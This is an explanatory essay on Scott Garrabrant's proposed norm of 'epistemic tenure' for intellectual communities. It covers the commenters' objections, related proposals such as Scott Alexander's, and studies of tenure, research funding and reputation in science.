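# Epistemic Tenure: Scott Garrabrant's Case for Protecting Researchers' Half-Baked Ideas

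## What Garrabrant argued

Epistemic tenure is a proposed norm for intellectual communities. When a respected thinker voices an idea that looks plainly wrong, people should keep listening to that person, and do so publicly. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.) Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), proposed the norm in *Epistemic Tenure*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong dated 18 February 2019. He worried that fear of losing other people's respect might stop good thinkers from having unusual ideas at all. He said at the start of the post that he was not sure how much he believed his own claim, and he was still unsure at the end.

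### Garrabrant, MIRI and LessWrong

In 2019 Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's account, its research between 2013 and 2018 focused on foundational mathematical problems that bear on alignment. As part of this research, Garrabrant worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan (2021) introduced him as a MIRI researcher with a doctorate in combinatorics from UCLA. The interview was about Garrabrant's framework for reasoning about time and cause, which MIRI's *June 2021 Newsletter* (2021) ranked among the institute's largest results to date.

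Garrabrant has since left MIRI, along with the rest of its agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had grown more doubtful that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI has since turned to public outreach and technical work on AI governance.

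LessWrong has the same roots, having grown out of blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2012 on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. It exists to help people reason and decide better, and it also hosts much discussion of AI safety. Garrabrant's post therefore proposed norms for a community he belonged to, which cares about both sound judgement and progress on a hard technical problem. The post drew 27 comments, several of them sceptical.

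### Two borrowed terms

The name comes from universities. The American Association of University Professors' (AAUP) *Tenure* defines a tenured appointment as an indefinite one that an institution can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency. Its main purpose is to protect academic freedom. The association reasons that professors who can lose their jobs over a lecture or an article are unlikely to risk addressing controversial subjects. Under the AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, teachers and researchers receive tenure after a probationary period.

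Garrabrant's version keeps the probation, since a thinker has to earn respect before there is anything to protect, and the idea that security makes people bolder. But epistemic tenure protects a thinker's audience, whose members have limited time, while academic tenure protects a post and a salary and obliges nobody to read the professor's papers. Garrabrant also leaves out the rules that make academic tenure a definite institution. He does not say who would grant epistemic tenure, how long it would last, or what would count as cause for ending it.

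Garrabrant's other term, "epistemic status", is more likely to confuse. He uses it to mean the respect that makes others listen to a person. On LessWrong and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, it usually means a short note at the top of a post about how far to trust it. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the latter forum, endorses a definition in which the note covers the author's confidence, the reputation the author will stake on the post and the tests the thesis has passed. One example it gives is "Pretty confident". Garrabrant apologised in the comments for using the phrase against its accepted meaning. "Standing" would be a clearer word. The two senses are related, because, as one commenter pointed out, an author with high standing may want to label a rough idea as low-confidence.

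### The case of Bob

Garrabrant builds the argument around an imaginary thinker, Bob, who has earned respect, perhaps by believing true things long before other people did or by coming up with ideas that others found very useful. Bob now announces a new belief. Both the belief and his reasons for it seem obviously wrong, and the listener even thinks they can see which mistake Bob is making and why.

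Garrabrant claims that the listener should still take Bob very seriously at this point, engage with the new belief and give him a decent share of attention. He adds that many people should do this, and do it publicly. Most people would instead quietly think less of Bob and move on.

One defence of this is that Bob might be right. Bob is smart, so his belief in something is evidence for it. Before he spoke, the listener trusted Bob's judgement about as much as their own, and when two equally reliable people disagree, neither has a strong reason to assume the other is wrong. This is an outside view, which judges the dispute from track records and similar cases rather than the details of the argument. Garrabrant thinks this defence is partly correct, but it is not the one he wants to make, so he asks the reader to concentrate on cases where Bob seems wrong even on the outside view. If Bob's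 last five pronouncements on this particular subject had all failed, a listener who cared only about the odds of Bob being right this time would have no reason to stay, but Garrabrant thinks there may be another reason to.

Garrabrant begins with Bob's standing, which makes people listen when he talks. Bob may enjoy that for its own sake, and if he has opinions about which problems the field should work on, he can also use it to steer people towards those problems. So when he has an idea that others will think foolish, he may keep quiet to avoid losing standing he could use for something more important.

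Garrabrant worries more that Bob will never have the idea than that he will hide it, which Garrabrant does not find so bad in itself. Someone who hides an idea can still think about it in private, discuss it with a friend, find the flaw, or present it years later with better arguments. But people find it hard to hold one set of beliefs while speaking from another, and a person who must always sound sensible in public may find it easier to let his private beliefs change to match.

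Garrabrant compares this to back-propagation, in which an algorithm trains a neural network by comparing its output with the desired output, then working backwards through the layers and adjusting each one to reduce the error. He suggests that judgements about what Bob says may likewise change how Bob comes up with things to say. As he describes it, even without scolding Bob, listeners press him to keep saying new and interesting things that they agree with, and a thinker who adapts to that reward will become original only in directions his audience already likes.

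If this happens, Garrabrant says, the loss could be both large and invisible. A community can notice when Bob stops talking about a topic, but it can't notice a thought that nobody had, and Bob may not notice either.

### Why the protection has to be public

Garrabrant writes that the point of considering Bob's bad idea is how it "might HAVE BEEN good"; the idea's actual merits matter little. Bob reached it through a risky kind of thinking that produces many failures and occasionally something valuable. He was willing to think that way because he trusted that he would not lose too much standing if he failed. Hearing him out afterwards is like keeping a promise. Ignoring him would save time now, but he could no longer rely on that promise.

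Garrabrant wants the promise to be public because a promise only changes behaviour if people know about it. Bob cannot rely on respect that a listener keeps private, and neither can a younger researcher who is watching what happens to people who say strange things. Many people also need to make the promise, since no single listener can guarantee Bob's standing. Garrabrant wants Bob "and other people like Bob" to be able to trust that the community will not cast them out over a bad idea.

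Garrabrant still wants to judge Bob's beliefs, at least in part, and to move forward when Bob is wrong. When a commenter asked whether he meant false encouragement, he said no, and that he meant giving Bob enough of a platform for his ideas to get a real hearing. He does not resolve the difficulty that open criticism is itself a judgement, which Bob will hear. His proposal requires listeners to be able to tell Bob that an idea is bad without teaching him to stop having ideas of that kind. Several commenters doubted that listeners could do this, or that they should try.

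### The limits Garrabrant set

Garrabrant presents this as a trade-off. The community gets better at sorting true ideas from false ones, which he calls group epistemics, when people turn their attention away from bad beliefs. But an individual thinks better when aiming at the truth and ignoring what everyone else thinks, so a policy that helps Bob think can make the community worse at sorting. Attention is also scarce, so giving it to Bob leaves less for someone with a good idea. Garrabrant concludes that he cannot give out even his own personal tenure too freely, though he offers no rule for how much is too much.

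He also allows that other norms might achieve the same thing with fewer drawbacks. A community could give people less standing to begin with, and try to judge arguments without regard to who makes them. Bob would then have little to lose by being wrong. Garrabrant notes that this has drawbacks too. He does not spell them out, but one is clear from his own account of the outside view, which is that readers who ignore names lose the evidence that a track record provides.

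Garrabrant writes that if he came to think epistemic tenure was a bad idea for LessWrong or for AI safety, it would probably be because existing mechanisms already provided enough of it. Respected people do tend to get a hearing for odd ideas without any special norm. His proposal is about whether they should get more of a hearing than they do now, and he does not try to measure how much of one they already get.

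Last, he wonders whether the practice might be good when it is implicit and bad when it is explicit. This is in some tension with the demand for publicity, but the two are compatible. People can engage with Bob's strange ideas where everyone can see the pattern, without announcing a rule or listing who has tenure. It is less clear whether an unstated pattern would reassure Bob enough.

### A numerical illustration

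Garrabrant gives no figures. The ones below are invented, and serve only to show how the parts of the trade-off fit together.

Suppose Bob voices 10 wild ideas a year if he trusts that his standing is safe, and 4 if he does not. Each idea has a 5% chance of being good, and a good idea is worth 100 units to the community, so a wild idea is worth 5 units on average. With protection, people give every idea a serious hearing, which takes 2 units of attention. Without protection, they give each one a quick look, which takes 0.5. Assume for now that either is enough to recognise a good idea.

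- With protection: 10 × (5 − 2) = 30 units a year.
- Without protection: 4 × (5 − 0.5) = 18 units a year.

Protection comes out 12 units ahead, even though Bob produces only one good idea every two years and the community spends most of its effort on bad ones. This result depends heavily on the 5% figure.

| Chance that a wild idea is good | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 18 |
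| 3% | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 0 | 6 |
| 1% | −10 | 2 |

Protection breaks even if the six ideas Bob would voice only when protected have a 3% chance each. He voices the other four either way, so their benefit doesn't affect the comparison. Protection takes 20 − 2 = 18 extra units of attention, and six ideas with a 3% chance each are worth exactly 18 units. The hit rate that matters is therefore that of the six extra ideas, not Bob's overall rate. If fear mainly removes his worst ideas, those six could fall well below 3% while the four he still voices do better than 5%, and protection would then take more attention than it is worth.

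The result also depends on how many ideas Bob voices without protection. If he voiced 7 instead of 4, at the original 5%, the community would get 31.5 units and would do slightly better not to protect him. However, the assumption about quick looks favors the unprotected case. If a quick look caught only half of the good ideas, the 18 units would shrink to 8.

On these numbers, the community does best if it gives all ten ideas a quick look without scaring Bob, which neither policy achieves. It would then get 10 × 4.5 = 45 units. The alternative of ignoring who is speaking is attractive because it could produce this result, provided that it leaves Bob unafraid.

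### What evidence could settle

How much attention a community should spend for the sake of rare good ideas is partly a question of values. Much of the rest of Garrabrant's argument consists of factual claims, and evidence could count for or against each of them:

- Respected thinkers lose standing when they say something that looks foolish, or at least expect to. One could follow what happens to scientists' reputations after a public error.
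- The prospect of that loss reduces the number of unusual ideas they produce. One could compare people in secure and insecure positions.
- The missing ideas include enough good ones to pay for the attention. This calls for a look at the best and the worst of what secure people produce, because an average would hide the difference.
- A public show of continued respect removes the fear. Security of other kinds, such as a guaranteed salary, may work differently.
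- Existing habits do not already supply enough protection.

The claim that matters most to Garrabrant is also the hardest to test, because records of what people publish cannot show whether a missing idea was hidden or never occurred to anyone. Asking people directly may not help much either. Garrabrant suspected a mild effect of this kind in his own writing, but he did not trust introspection to rule out a larger one.

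## Objections and rival proposals

Several commenters on *Epistemic Tenure* were willing to accept that other people's judgements can change which ideas Bob has, but doubted that this would be a loss.

### Should criticism reach Bob's thinking?

A commenter called Dagon wanted Bob to hear when he was wrong, so that his later ideas would be better, and wanted to trust him somewhat less after an error without writing him off. If Garrabrant meant only that people should keep using Bob's good ideas and judge his new ones fairly, Dagon agreed, but thought this neither controversial nor new. Dagon did not much care who produced an idea, and advised listeners to work out which subjects an otherwise excellent thinker is bad at and not waste time on his ideas about them.

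Another commenter tentatively sided with Dagon, suggesting that back-propagation from other people's responses may be part of how anyone gets better at having ideas. The same person also offered a possible defence of Garrabrant's view. Having ideas involves at least two stages, generating candidates and filtering out the bad ones, and most people would do better if they generated more freely. The commenter did not know how to make criticism improve Bob's filter without also making him generate less. When Bob learns that an idea was bad, his critics can't control whether he becomes quicker to discard such ideas or stops having them.

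The invented figures used earlier assumed that 5% of Bob's wild ideas were good with or without protection. Suppose instead that criticism raises the unprotected Bob's rate to 8%. The community then gets 4 × (8 − 0.5) = 30 units a year from his four ideas, the same as from the protected Bob's ten, so protection brings no net benefit. The unprotected Bob has fewer good ideas, 0.32 a year instead of 0.5, but he takes up 2 units of attention instead of 20. He could reach 8% without learning very much. If he dropped six of his ten ideas at random, 5% of the remaining four would still be good, and if he dropped only bad ones, 12.5% would be.

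This comparison assumes that only the unprotected Bob learns from criticism. Garrabrant wanted people to engage with Bob's idea and still judge it, and a serious hearing should give Bob more detailed criticism than a quick look. If the protected Bob also reached 8%, protection would yield 10 × (8 − 2) = 60 units. Dagon's objection is therefore strongest against a community that shows respect by going easy on Bob. If the community criticises him fully and keeps listening, the objection must also assume that Bob learns only when his errors lower his standing, which Dagon did not argue for.

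One commenter replied to Dagon's side that the group might not understand what it is correcting. If Bob was surprisingly right in the past, something in his thinking differs from the group's, and people who try to fix his mistakes may damage the part they never understood. They may wrongly believe that his first success was luck, or that they have already learned whatever produced it. The commenter thought that most people who back crackpot ideas should end up losing the group's attention, but that someone who has been surprisingly right before should be able to remain a maverick without losing all of it.

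The rejoinder was that ordinary induction makes a special norm unnecessary. If Bob has repeatedly said things that sounded obviously wrong and turned out to be right, his record is reason enough to listen next time. But Garrabrant's Bob may not have such a record, since he could have earned respect just by having useful ideas. The rejoinder works for someone whose strange claims usually succeed. It doesn't settle how to treat someone whose wild ideas mostly fail but succeed more often than expected. The objector agreed that a community should avoid stifling such people but didn't want them to lose touch with reality, and compared them to successful writers, who win the freedom to ignore their editors and don't always use it well.

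Another argument was that attention to Bob's bad ideas is partly worthwhile anyway. If a usually reliable thinker says something obviously wrong, something has gone wrong in his method, and finding out what could teach everyone more than polishing an idea that is already mostly correct. Hearing Bob out would therefore waste less attention than it seems to, but someone still has to divide up limited attention. As another commenter pointed out, people will treat that division as a score whatever its purpose, and the score can affect how they think.

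### When Bob still looks unreasonable

Thrasymachus, who had also written a defence of strong epistemic modesty, disagreed with Garrabrant more directly. Strong epistemic modesty is the view that people should follow an idealised consensus of experts and give hardly any weight to the position they find most persuasive themselves.

Thrasymachus thought Bob's record should count. Bob might be an "epistemic venture capitalist", whose apparently wild ideas mostly fail but turn out right more often than chance, and that could earn his next idea some attention. But Thrasymachus argued that if a listener considers all this and still finds the belief unreasonable, and Bob unreasonable for holding it, the listener should dismiss the idea. The listener should usually also think somewhat less of Bob, because saying something stupid despite his merits probably reflects a flaw in how he thinks. One error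 should not disqualify him for good, since even the best thinkers can err badly.

This is close to the case Garrabrant asked readers to concentrate on, and he and Thrasymachus give opposite advice about it. Thrasymachus treats Bob's standing as a forecast of how good his future ideas will be, and a forecast should respond to new evidence. Garrabrant treats it both as a forecast and as part of what makes Bob willing to take risks. A listener could partly satisfy both by privately lowering the forecast while still listening to Bob's ideas, although Bob would have reason to worry if he knew.

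Thrasymachus accepted that lowering Bob's standing would discourage people like Bob to some degree, and that this matters. Brilliant thinkers often seem badly calibrated: their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, tend to recommend distrusting one's intuition, canvassing many views and researching a topic carefully before taking a position. Intellectual progress needs both kinds of people. If nobody can be both very inventive and very well calibrated, a community should divide the labour between them. Whether it should do more for people like Bob then depends on which kind it is short of, and Thrasymachus noted that this may differ between communities.

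Thrasymachus still suspected that epistemic tenure would usually do harm, by encouraging cranks, letting through too much noise and weakening the habit of doing one's homework. It might also leave people like Bob with too little guidance. Thrasymachus recalled a Nobel laureate mentioning the idea that prizewinners should go on to tackle the hard problem of consciousness (why physical processes give rise to experience), and thought it a terrible idea. Thrasymachus preferred the example of the economist Scott Sumner, who in Thrasymachus's view pursues his own line of argument when he does research and takes the outside view when he judges the result. If Bob could do that, he could present a wild idea with his own low estimate of its chances, and he would have less to lose when it failed. This assumes that Bob can keep the two attitudes apart, and Garrabrant's worry began with the thought that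 people find something similar hard.

### Thinkers who succeed once

A later commenter objected that Bob has probably already done his best work. Most people never have a brilliant idea and very few have several, so one success is weak evidence that more will follow. The commenter could think of many public intellectuals who had one great idea and now mostly talk nonsense about other things, which people take seriously only because they already grant a kind of epistemic tenure. The commenter thought it would be better if these intellectuals had to show the merit of each new idea almost from scratch, but made an exception for rare geniuses. John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing, might have achieved less if he had needed to compete as an ordinary scientist every time.

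In the invented figures, protecting a Bob whose wild ideas are good 5% of the time gains 12 units a year, and protecting one whose ideas are good only 1% of the time loses 12. If a community cannot tell the two apart, it gains from protecting all its respected thinkers only if more than half are the 5% kind. If nine in ten are at 1%, the tenth's ideas would need to be good 21% of the time just to make up for the others. The objection is therefore strongest where a community grants tenure for a single success and cannot withdraw it. Studies of scientists' careers offer evidence on how often they repeat their successes.

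Another commenter reached a related conclusion through counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it gives the player $10,000 only if it had predicted that the player would pay $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now gains the player nothing, but players who would pay do better on average. Garrabrant's listener similarly gives attention to an idea he thinks is bad for the sake of ideas that might have been good.

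The commenter added that "tenure" is a poor metaphor, since a listener's confidence that Bob's ideas might have been good can change over time. Protection that lapses after enough failures would address much of the worry about one-time successes. But the commenter also noted that the listener's changing confidence affects Bob. If he knows that his next failure could end his protection, he still has some of his original reason to be careful.

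### What high standing does to people

Garrabrant assumes that secure standing frees people to think. One commenter quoted an older LessWrong post, *High Status and Stupidity*, which opens by suggesting that status makes people "effectively stupid" because it is harder for them to change a public position without losing face. Epistemic tenure might make Bob more willing to voice risky ideas, but it might also make him feel that he has more face to lose. The commenter added that people who have achieved high status may also lose interest in whatever won it for them. They keep up an appearance of interest and occasionally defend their position, but they no longer feel a strong need to know the truth.

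The first mechanism may not apply to a Bob who believes he can be wrong without losing respect. The second is harder for Garrabrant to answer, because a promise of continued respect can't restore curiosity. There is little evidence for either. *High Status and Stupidity* relies on an impression that many high-status people would have been easier to have an intelligent conversation with before they succeeded, and its author admits to not having tracked many careers over time. Successful people also have less time for strangers, which could produce the same impression. Psychologists have studied a related question, whether status makes people harsher towards those who disagree with them. Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides describe the earlier evidence as mixed on whether status generally makes people treat others better or worse.

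Another critic thought that people who want good ideas should develop courage, because without it fear distorts their ideas, and removing one source of fear leaves the rest. The critic added that courage takes up none of the audience's attention. This is sensible advice for Bob but less useful as a policy for a community, which would then hear mainly from people who are already bold, whether or not their ideas are good. Courage also helps most against a fear that Bob knows he has, and Garrabrant was worried about effects that Bob would not notice.

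### Hypotheses and conclusions

Most of the harm that critics expected from epistemic tenure would come from deference, adopting a view because of who holds it without assessing the reasons. One commenter on *Epistemic Tenure* proposed a way to listen to Bob without deferring to him. Listeners can treat a person as a source of conclusions, a source of hypotheses, or something in between. If Carol has studied a topic closely and concluded that something is true, a listener who trusts her conclusions will act for now as if it probably is. If Alice insists that something is true, a listener who trusts her only for hypotheses will consider it worth more thought. The commenter thought that tenure as a source of conclusions would have much greater downsides than tenure as a source of hypotheses.

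Garrabrant asked for attention, engagement and a platform. A source of hypotheses can have all of these, so the distinction limits the harm to readers while leaving most of his proposal in place. It also protects Bob's thinking if he values his standing because it gets people to examine his ideas. But if he wants to steer the field towards the problems he thinks important, he needs people to accept some of his conclusions, and he could still lose that influence by sounding foolish.

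Just over a week after Garrabrant's post, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) made a similar argument from the reader's side in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*. He imagined a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half true and as important as relativity. He thought it would be the most valuable object in the world, and still pretty good if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true. He saw original thinkers as boxes like this. Isaac Newton spent much of his time looking for codes in the Bible. Alexander attributed both the codes and the theory of gravity to an unusual sensitivity to patterns, and physicists could use the theory while ignoring the codes.

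Alexander therefore recommended positive selection, a term he took from the writer Alyssa Vance, which means ruling thinkers in for one good idea rather than ruling them out for one bad one, as negative selection does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *negative and positive selection* illustrated the difference with dice. Five four-sided dice have a higher average total than one twenty-sided die, 12.5 against 10.5. But the single die is the better choice for someone looking for a rare exceptional result, because it reaches 20 once in 20 throws, and the five dice do so only once in 1,024. Another commenter defended negative selection for large organisations, where an insubordinate data-entry clerk does more harm than a brilliant one does good.

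Alexander's optimism depends on hypotheses being very valuable when true and easy to reject when false. In the numerical example, Bob's six extra ideas break even at a success rate of 3% if a good idea is worth 100 units. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a good idea would have to be worth 3,000 units for them to break even. One reader of *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* expected that a box with a 1% success rate would go unused if the experiments were expensive. Another warned that if half of a thinker's claims are obviously false, most of the others are probably false in subtler ways. This reader reported spending probably tens of hours checking one scholar's work in areas close to their own specialism. Alexander had allowed for some of this, writing that 99 stupid ideas should make a reader more suspicious of the hundredth, and that people who can't tell when a writer is wrong should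 stick to writers who reliably represent conventional wisdom.

Alexander's proposal mainly benefits readers, and it offers Bob much less than Garrabrant's does. Alexander would like false claims to be obviously false, so that readers can reject them quickly. He also thinks "respect" is the wrong thing to ask of a writer who supplies ideas for others to evaluate. If everyone read this way, Bob would have little standing to lose, and the community might get the best outcome in the numerical example, quick looks that do not scare him. But a few readers adopting the habit privately would not reassure him.

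In February 2019, a commenter named Anna wrote that she regretted following a similar rule. She had encouraged people to keep listening to a man because he was a source of new ideas, even though many of them found his arguments obviously bad. She argued that communities build on what people in good standing agree about, so they need some way to decide who is in good standing, and that a thinker can mislead even people who come to him only for hypotheses. Alexander mostly agreed, and replied that he had been thinking of books, since people filter ideas less well in person.

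In 2021 Anna apologised for her part in the man's ostracism, which she now called unjust and harmful to him and to the community. He had been criticising her and others intensely, and she thought her dislike of this had contributed to her earlier comment, although it had not been her conscious reason. She still had reservations about his behaviour, but she now thought communities should protect people by giving them more information, not by discouraging them from talking to someone. This is one person's account of one case, but it exposes a weakness in the advice to lower Bob's standing when he seems unreasonable, because listeners may be responding partly to something other than his reasoning.

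Two other commenters, cousin_it and gjm, preferred to have a few "angel investors" of attention, people or communities who could examine a wide range of strange ideas, knowing that most will fail, and pass on the ones that survive to a larger and more demanding audience. Garrabrant and Alexander both seem to assume a single policy for how seriously everyone takes each thinker. Relying on a few investors would take up far less attention than a serious hearing from everyone. It would also give Bob a dependable audience, though a smaller one than the "many people" Garrabrant asked for. Whether that is enough depends on whose respect Bob is afraid of losing.

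### Labels and private drafts

Bob could also protect himself. The commenter who mentioned labels for rough ideas suggested "epistemic status: exploratory", which might lead readers to judge him less harshly if an idea failed. A commenter on *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* went further, suggesting that an author could publish a whole book developing a theory while saying in the preface that it may not apply to the real world, but recognised that audiences might ignore the disclaimer. A label may also free Bob to explore an idea without staking his reputation on it. But he can't honestly use one for something he firmly believes, and Garrabrant's example concerns a belief.

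The other method is to share drafts privately. In January 2019, the month before Garrabrant's post, LessWrong users discussed the practice in *why is so much discussion happening in private google docs*. The user who asked had noticed that private drafts about AI safety often drew around ten times as many comments as a typical post on the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research. Many of the comments came from people who almost never wrote in public, and if the author left their arguments out of the final version, people without access to the draft never saw them.

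Thrasymachus defended seeking private feedback before publishing. An author can choose the best critics, build on existing relationships, and "mess up privately" without leaving an embarrassing mistake on the public record. Readers can then take publication as a sign that the author is willing to stake a reputation on the work. Private feedback also keeps Bob's worst ideas from the public. It may protect his ability to generate ideas better than a label does, since he can say what he believes to people who will take it seriously.

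Private drafts are less useful to people outside the right circles. Thrasymachus considered this the biggest drawback, and hoped that insiders would look out for outsiders who made good public comments and invite them in. Someone replied that people generally don't do this. Another participant found private documents more stressful than public discussion because they feared that a dumb comment would mean no more invitations. They had gained access to a couple of important drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking. A participant who had expected private spaces to feel safer said this significantly changed their view, and concluded that such spaces may feel safe mostly to the author and less so to the people commenting.

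## Studies of scientists: security, tolerance of failure and reputation

Garrabrant's critics doubted that people like Bob need more protection, or that a community would gain much by providing it. Related studies of scientists have measured what academics work on once their jobs are secure, how people respond to funding or pay that doesn't penalize early failure, how much a famous name helps a paper, and whether scientists repeat their successes. Much of the evidence is indirect, because tenure and long grants protect a scientist's income rather than their standing among peers.

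### Tenure

If fear of failure holds scientists back, their work should become more unusual once they have a job for life. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines at American universities, from five years before tenure to five years after. They counted a paper as novel if at least about a tenth of the pairs of journals it cited together were rarer than chance would predict.

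The share of novel papers rose slightly after tenure, by about 1.6 percentage points when comparing a person's papers within the same subfield and 0.7 points within the same journal. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, and nearly all kept at least one old one. Garrabrant would predict changes in this direction. However, novelty did not rise sharply at tenure, so people may simply branch out as their careers go on. An unusual reference list, the measure of novelty here, is also very different from an idea that looks plainly wrong.

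After tenure, however, a smaller share of academics' papers reached the top 5% for citations in their subfield and year, and the total number of such papers generally fell too. A critic could take this as a sign that bolder work is mostly worse, but some of the fall may come from how universities choose whom to keep. Academics who happened to publish a hit early were more likely to get tenure and so enter the sample, and their hit rate would tend to drop afterwards even if tenure had no effect.

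Tenure doesn't reliably increase output, either. Output rose steeply until about the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics (the field closest to Garrabrant's own work), economics, business, sociology and political science. The change came at tenure whether people were 6 or 14 years past their doctorates, and comparable researchers in Europe and in US government agencies showed no such change. Even so, Tripodi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove that tenure caused the changes.

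Tenure may have a small effect on novelty because other scientists still judge tenured researchers by their output. In *Risky Business* (2026), the science writer George Musser describes research by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, who argue that this judgment makes scientists play safe, since even forgiving peers prefer a finished paper to a story about a risk that failed. If they are right, the tenure results weakly support Garrabrant on boldness and provide little evidence about what protecting a person's standing could achieve.

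### Funding that forgives early failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi got the grant and put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

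Capecchi is a good example of Bob, except that he went ahead without protection. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell his story in *Incentives and Creativity* and suggest that it may be atypical. To find out whether more scientists would take such risks if their funding allowed it, they studied 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at first, and lets them change direction. If it drops someone, it funds them for two more years while they wind down. NIH grants typically ran for three to five years, funded specified projects and were hard to renew after a failure.

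The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on grants such as the NIH's. Because funding was not assigned at random, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They excluded people with no close counterpart, which left 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners.

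The study's preferred estimate is that a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the top 1% for citations by 97%. The effect appeared only four or five years after appointment, so a funder that judged people after three years would have missed it. Hughes investigators also moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords.

These figures are relevant to the example of Bob's ten ideas, where the result depended on how good his six extra ideas were. If output rises by 39% and top papers by 97%, the additional papers are about two and a half times as likely to be top papers as the ones the scientist would have published anyway. This estimate is rough, because the investigators may have changed all their work instead of adding some bold papers to it. A critic who thinks fear mainly removes people's worst ideas would expect the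 opposite, that the additional papers would be less likely to be top papers.

The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign of riskier research. Since total output rose by a similar proportion, it isn't clear that a larger share of their papers did this poorly. This comparison is rough too, because the two estimates come from different methods.

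The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent achievements helped predict the second decision but not the first. These limits on protection resemble the suggestion in the comments on Garrabrant's post that Bob's protection should lapse after enough failures. The institute also gave its investigators detailed criticism from eminent scientists, which suggests that a community can judge Bob's ideas thoroughly and still support him.

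This is probably the best evidence for Garrabrant's case from real scientific careers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Hughes investigators also had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The selection panel may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new.

### A laboratory test

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of pay. Their experiments had 379 participants in total. In the main experiment, each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location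 was the school, but it required a very different recipe and price, so participants who looked for the best strategy were likely to lose money at first.

| How participants were paid | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods only | 80% |
| The same, but with dismissal for low early profits and a payment if dismissed | 65% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
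| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods, with dismissal for low early profits | 45% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |

People whose early mistakes reduced their pay mostly stayed near their existing strategy. This supports Garrabrant's claim that the prospect of a loss narrows what people try. The experiment also partly addresses the worry about unseen ideas, because Ederer and Manso knew which strategy was best and could count the people who missed it. However, the researchers could not tell whether someone had thought of the school and rejected it or had never considered it.

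These results also offer some support to critics who want Bob to remain accountable. People on a fixed wage lost nothing by failing, but they did worse than people whose pay ignored early losses and rewarded later success. Only 55% of those on a fixed wage kept careful records of what they had tried, against 82% of those who would later earn a share of the profits. Epistemic tenure would resemble the better scheme if Bob's good ideas still raised his standing and his bad ones did not lower it. It would be more like the fixed wage if he kept everyone's attention whatever he did.

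The dismissal results raise a problem for the proposal that protection should lapse. Participants who knew that a bad start could end the experiment were much less likely to find the school, although a payment on dismissal partly offset this effect. The Hughes institute's two years of further funding may work in a similar way. However, Ederer and Manso designed a simulated lemonade business in which exploring was worthwhile and only money was at stake. Bob's listeners don't know whether there is anything better to find, and Bob may also worry about looking foolish.

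### What a famous name already buys

Garrabrant thought that existing habits might already give respected people enough of a hearing. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two of the team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the early-career researcher Sabiou Inoua. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Each invitation named Smith, Inoua or no one as the author.

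Among people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named no one and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Naming Smith therefore made people somewhat more willing to review the paper, but most still declined.

The author's name made far more difference to reviewers' verdicts. To measure this, Huber and colleagues used the 313 reports from reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation and only then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's information as more novel and its conclusions as better supported by the data.

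The experiment mostly favours the critics. Eminent people already get a better hearing, and much of that benefit seems to come from deference, which is what critics feared from epistemic tenure. But the experiment also shows how much someone like Smith could lose if his standing fell, and Garrabrant's argument starts from Bob's reluctance to risk that loss. The experiment used one competent paper in one field, so it can't show how colleagues would treat Smith after he had said something that looked absurd.

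Some evidence suggests that eminence doesn't always help. When Hughes investigators applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008, reviewers scored their applications worse than those of the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues think this may reflect the NIH's caution about exploratory work, though they add that scientists with secure funding may put less effort into their applications.

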